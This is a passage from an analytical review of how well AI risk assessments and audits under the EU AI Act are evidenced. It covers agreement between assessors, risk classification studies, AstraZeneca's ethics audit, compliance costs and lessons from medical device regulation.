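| *Gaps in AI-Compliant Complementary Governance Frameworks’ Suitability* | 37 documents | Gaps and obstacles, especially for small firms and public bodies |
| Brecker and colleagues | 50 articles from 2,103 search results | Challenges that hold assessment back |
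| Folberth and colleagues | 73 articles from 4,370 search results | Problems and proposed legal instruments |
| Xia and colleagues | 16 frameworks | Principles, stakeholders, life-cycle stages, fields and methods |
| Stahl and colleagues | 38 impact assessments from 181 documents | Purpose, scope, process, transparency and difficulties |

None of these reviews gives the share of works that include an empirical test, so they cannot support a claim such as "one method in ten has been tried out".

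Both reviews could also easily have missed existing trials because of how they selected articles. Folberth and colleagues left out articles about particular sectors, including health, education and work, which is where a trial of a hiring tool would appear. Brecker and colleagues searched only titles and discarded 1,366 articles on feasibility or on applications of the technology.

### Coverage: lists compared with lists

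Researchers often test a method's coverage by comparing it with a list of known risks, but later papers can misreport the results. Madhavan and colleagues found that the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, overlooks 69% of the risks they had identified themselves. The 2025 review cites their paper but wrongly states that ALTAI, a checklist for trustworthy AI from a Commission expert group, overlooks 69% of known AI security vulnerabilities. Later it attributes the same figure to several frameworks together.

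Even a correct figure of this kind doesn't show what assessors find when they use the document it describes. Lists of fundamental rights are easy to obtain, yet the organisations that the EU's rights agency interviewed assessed few of those rights. Developers' reports on general-purpose models also leave out most social impacts.

A stronger test would count how many known faults assessors find in a real system. The studies of STPA, a hazard analysis method, come closest to this. But the analysts did not start from a system with known faults, so nobody can tell how many causes they missed.

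### Agreement between assessors

Assessors agree well when the procedure leaves them little to judge. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) analyses threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. One rater first placed each threat in a severity band. Eight people from universities and companies then rated 25 of the threats by answering 21 narrow questions about each, and a fixed formula turned their answers into a band. The resulting band matched the original in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%). The raters were also given the threats already described, whereas finding and describing them is the hardest part of the work for the vendor of a CV tool.

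Agreement is lower when assessors have to interpret documents. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 18 and differed by at most one point on 29. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.58 when the penalty for a disagreement grew in proportion to its size and 0.73 when it grew with the square of its size. The same data could therefore count as "moderate" or "substantial" agreement, depending on the penalty. The 0.69 that Schnitzer and colleagues reached for sorting the AI Act's requirements falls between these two values.

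The assessors disagreed mostly where a document described a control but they found no file or automated check to prove it, which is more useful to know than the coefficient. Assessors will constantly face this problem with the CV vendor's technical documentation. For example, one may accept a paragraph that promises quarterly bias tests, while another wants to see the last four results.

#### When experts disagree on principle

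*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) measured how closely three expert raters agreed in safety testing of mental health AI. It used the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters. For a single rater, the correlation was below 0.40 on every factor, which counts as "poor". The lowest value, 0.087, was for boundaries and ethical disclaimers, which bear directly on safety.

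Asking more experts helps less than one might hope. If one rater has a reliability of r, the average of k raters has

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.087 and three raters, this gives 0.22. Reaching 0.60 would take about 16 raters, and a hospital will not find that many people to rate one risk. Averaging would also hide that the experts disagreed systematically, according to different clinical schools of thought. Rating how seriously a hiring tool interferes with equal treatment seems closer to this case than to the payment protocol. Lawyers, recruiters and nurses may well disagree about it for good reasons, and an impact assessment that records only their average rating omits those reasons.

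#### When high agreement means little

Automated scoring doesn't remove the problem. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), an automated judge scored 57 interactions about rheumatology cases twice under identical settings. It gave the same risk level both times in 88% of cases, but the weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.16. For a score of whether answers followed policy, raw agreement was slightly lower (84%) but kappa was much higher (0.79).

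A judge can agree with itself 88% of the time and still score only 0.16 on a chance-corrected measure if almost all cases get the same rating. If the 0.16 is treated as an ordinary kappa, chance alone would produce about 86% agreement. The many routine cases make it easy for the judge to repeat itself, so 88% agreement is little evidence that it can pick out the few dangerous ones. A vendor that advertises "88% consistent risk ratings" should therefore also publish how many systems received each rating.

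### Is the system high-risk at all?

A provider first has to decide whether its system falls into the high-risk class. Studies of that decision measure somewhat different things.

In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), a language model generated 138 uses of AI in phones and wearable devices and sorted them into the Act's risk classes. Two of the researchers also classified the uses by hand, and they agreed with the model on 85% of them. A compliance expert then examined the rest and confirmed that the model had been wrong. The paper does not report that the expert checked the 85%, where the researchers and the model could have made the same mistakes.

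*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tests automated risk classification on generated scenarios. The system found 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of the scenarios it labelled high-risk were high-risk. The line between limited and minimal risk was much less clear, and small changes in wording could move a scenario from one category to the other. Confusing these two categories is less serious than missing a high-risk system.

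Real systems are harder to classify than generated ones. In 2023 appliedAI, a Munich initiative that helps companies adopt AI, examined 106 business systems under the draft Act. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%. The final text and the Omnibus have since settled some of these doubts.

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied people who have to make the decision at work. They built a web tool that leads users through the Act's questions, with definitions and examples, and tested it with 78 employees of a company with over 100,000 staff. Eleven worked through one of their own AI projects while researchers watched, and 67 used the tool alone.

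Half of the respondents in the observed group felt confident using the tool without help. Of the 67, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question of whether another EU product law applies and requires an outside assessment. Answering it requires knowledge of about 20 laws. In the observed sessions, several people misclassified their systems because they read the questions on prohibited practices as covering any conceivable misuse.

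The vendor of the CV tool would find this easier, because recruitment is on the Annex III list. The study examined how employees worked and how confident they felt, so it cannot show how often they were right or whether colleagues would have agreed with them. An earlier study by Hanif and colleagues measured accuracy among people without legal training. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, it gave early evidence that such people can classify systems themselves, though it used a draft of the Act.

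### Trials in real organisations

#### AstraZeneca's audit

*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes the most detailed trial, which took place at the drug company AstraZeneca. Mökander and Floridi observed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an outside audit in late 2021. They joined meetings and interviewed 18 people, some of them several times. The auditor, a large professional services firm, checked whether the company followed the ethics principles it had published in 2020, such as fairness and transparency. It examined the company's overall governance and studied a number of projects in depth. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours.

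The auditors read documents and questioned managers and developers, but they did not test any AI system. One participant wondered aloud what the audit had to do with AI. The auditors could ask how staff had collected and cleaned the data for in-house systems, but for a system from an outside partner, an employee could only answer, "We don't have access to that data." A hospital that buys a CV tool may also lack access to the tool's data.

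AstraZeneca also had no complete inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on its departments to help choose which projects to review. A department could therefore have put forward its best work, although Mökander and Floridi do not report that any did.

The audit changed what people did, even before it began. Managers explained the principles to their teams, and departments set up procedures to have something to show. Some parts of the company still did not know about the main compliance document when the auditors arrived. This is fair evidence that announcing an audit prompts people to act. Mökander and Floridi chose to describe the process rather than measure its effects on the company's AI systems, so it is unknown whether the systems behaved any better afterwards.

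AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate. A second paper, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024), extends the observation to two years, and three members of the company's data office helped write it. The researchers disclose these ties, without which they may not have gained access to the company. In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), Mökander notes that most earlier research had treated such audits as theoretical.

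#### Two pilot audits

Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, tested their own audit procedure on two systems from members of a research consortium. One recommends settings for a safety component to engineers. It was almost ready for the market, and some of the original data and models were no longer accessible. The other is the vision module of GARMI, a robot that helps older people with rehabilitation exercises and stops if it detects pain in a person's face. That project was at such an early stage that the data and models were not yet accessible. The researchers conclude that "not all systems can be audited".

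The pilots still produced useful findings. The developers of the first system did not log which recommended settings the engineers chose, so nobody could tell whether the engineers simply took the top one. The auditors suggested shuffling the list in a trial to see whether engineers noticed a better setting further down. For GARMI, the auditors postponed questions of fairness until the project had produced more evidence, so the pilot could not establish whether the robot recognises pain equally well in different faces.

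Benbouzid and colleagues colour in each stage of a system's life cycle that they were able to audit, and propose this as a measure of "audit coverage". The colouring makes clear what an audit left out, but auditors can still miss faults in the stages they examine. The pilots had no comparison group, and the researchers did not check whether the advice reduced errors.

#### Conformity tools and sandboxes

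*Navigating AI Conformity* (von Zahn and colleagues, 2025) offers a design framework for assessing a system's fairness, explainability and performance. It is meant to help companies that lack skilled experts and face ambiguous guidelines. In interviews, the researchers asked practitioners to imagine that they were responsible for a fraud detection model, and showed them an early version of the software. Such interviews can show whether people understand a tool and would use it, but finding out whether it detects unfair models would require testing it on unfair models.

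Regulatory sandboxes should produce better evidence, because a company tries out its product under an authority's supervision and the authority sees both the system and its results. The AI Act requires member states to provide them. In a much-cited statistical study of a British sandbox for financial start-ups, Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements (2020) found that companies that entered went on to raise about 15% more capital than companies that had not. The extra capital benefits the companies, but it is not evidence that their customers came to less harm.

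### What it costs, and who is ready

The Commission's 2021 proposal estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It assumed that such a system costs about €170,000 to develop. These figures drew on a study by Renda and colleagues for the Commission. According to Mökander and Floridi, that study also puts the cost of certification higher, at €16,800 to €23,000 per system, or 10 to 14% of the development cost.

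No company had complied with the Act in 2021, so Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of compliance by multiplying the hours they expected each task to take by a wage. Their per-system figure excludes the cost of setting up a quality management system, which they put at €193,000 to €330,000. A large manufacturer probably has such a system already, but a small vendor with one CV tool may not, and its total cost could be about ten times the figure that people usually quote.

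Mökander and Floridi report that Haataja and Bryson supported the official cost estimates, while Mueller considered them too low because they ignore long-term effects such as lower investment in AI research. AstraZeneca's audit provides a rare figure from practice. It took 2,000 hours, which would cost €120,000 at an assumed €60 an hour. The audit covered the company's governance and several projects, so this is not a cost per system, and it included no technical tests.

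Figures on readiness need even more care, because many come from companies that sell compliance software or advice. These companies can easily recruit respondents from their own contacts, and a low readiness score helps them sell their products. Surveys by industry groups with a stake in the rules are more useful when they publish their sample. For example, appliedAI and several start-up associations surveyed 113 European AI start-ups in 2022, and 33% expected their systems to be high-risk, whereas the Commission had assumed 5 to 15% of all AI systems would be. Start-ups may build riskier products than other companies, or the respondents may have misread the draft.

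Scholarly work is more careful but does not give a readiness rate either. *Self-Service or Not?* covers one company, and the rights agency conducted only 38 interviews. The 2025 review argues convincingly that small firms and public bodies lack the staff for full compliance, but its evidence is mixed and includes a 2016 article on information security, written before the AI Act existed.

### Prediction and effect

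The agreement studies compare ratings with other ratings. To find out whether ratings predict harm, researchers would have to rate many tools and later count the harms to the people each tool was used on.

Poor agreement limits what such a study could find. In standard measurement theory, the share of variation in an outcome that a rating can explain is no greater than the rating's reliability. A risk score with a reliability of 0.16 could therefore explain at most 16% of the variation in later harm, even if it measured the right thing.

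Acting on a risk assessment also changes the outcome it was meant to predict. If the vendor rates the risk to foreign-trained nurses as high and then fixes the tool, no harm follows, and the rating looks like a false alarm. Researchers would need to compare later harm with the vendor's estimate of the risk remaining after the fix.

It is even harder to show that assessments improve outcomes. The studies of New York's audit law counted reports and impact ratios but did not measure whether hiring became fairer. Better evidence is scarce for several reasons.

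*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the main European duties do not apply yet. The first full year of data on the Annex III systems will be 2028.

The assessment files are confidential. Mökander and Floridi had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could watch the auditors at work. Brecker and colleagues cite COMPAS, an American program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Its owner treats the calculations as trade secrets.

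There is no natural comparison group, because the duties start on the same day throughout the EU. Researchers could compare new hiring tools with those that are exempt from the Act because vendors sold them earlier. But the older tools will differ in many other ways, and a vendor with a weak product has the most reason to rush it to market before the deadline.

Studies would also have to be large. Suppose assessment lowers the share of strong foreign-trained nurses in the bottom half of the list from 21% to 16%. A study would need about 950 such nurses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. If each hospital gets 100 of them a year, that means following ten hospitals with assessed tools and ten without for a year. If tools typically differ by 4 percentage points for reasons unrelated to assessment, the study would need twice as many hospitals. Somebody would have to judge independently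 which applicants were strong.

### What older duties can teach

Data protection impact assessments have been compulsory in the EU since May 2018. The rights agency's interviews suggest that such a duty makes organisations pay attention to the subject it covers, since data protection was among the few areas they did assess. The interviews do not show whether people's data are safer as a result. The GDPR does not require organisations to publish their assessments, so outsiders cannot easily compare careful ones with careless ones. Counting reported data breaches before and after 2018 would not help much, because the same law introduced a general duty to report them.

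Evidence from medical devices is stronger. Hwang and colleagues (BMJ, 2016) followed 309 heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in the EU, the United States or both. Of those approved first in the EU, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the US. After they adjusted for other differences, the rate was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in the EU (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

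At that time, US regulators generally demanded evidence that a high-risk device was effective, while European notified bodies mainly checked that it was safe and performed as the maker intended. The result suggests that what an assessment checks matters, and that having an outside assessor is not enough. This is not proof, because manufacturers chose where to apply first and may have taken their less mature products to Europe. Patients in Europe also got some useful devices earlier, a benefit that a count of recalls leaves out.

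Outside checks can fail completely, as they did with the French implant maker PIP. A notified body audited its quality system for years without discovering that the company was filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually many ruptures. When a CV tool wrongly ranks a nurse low, nobody is in a position like the surgeons' to report the error.
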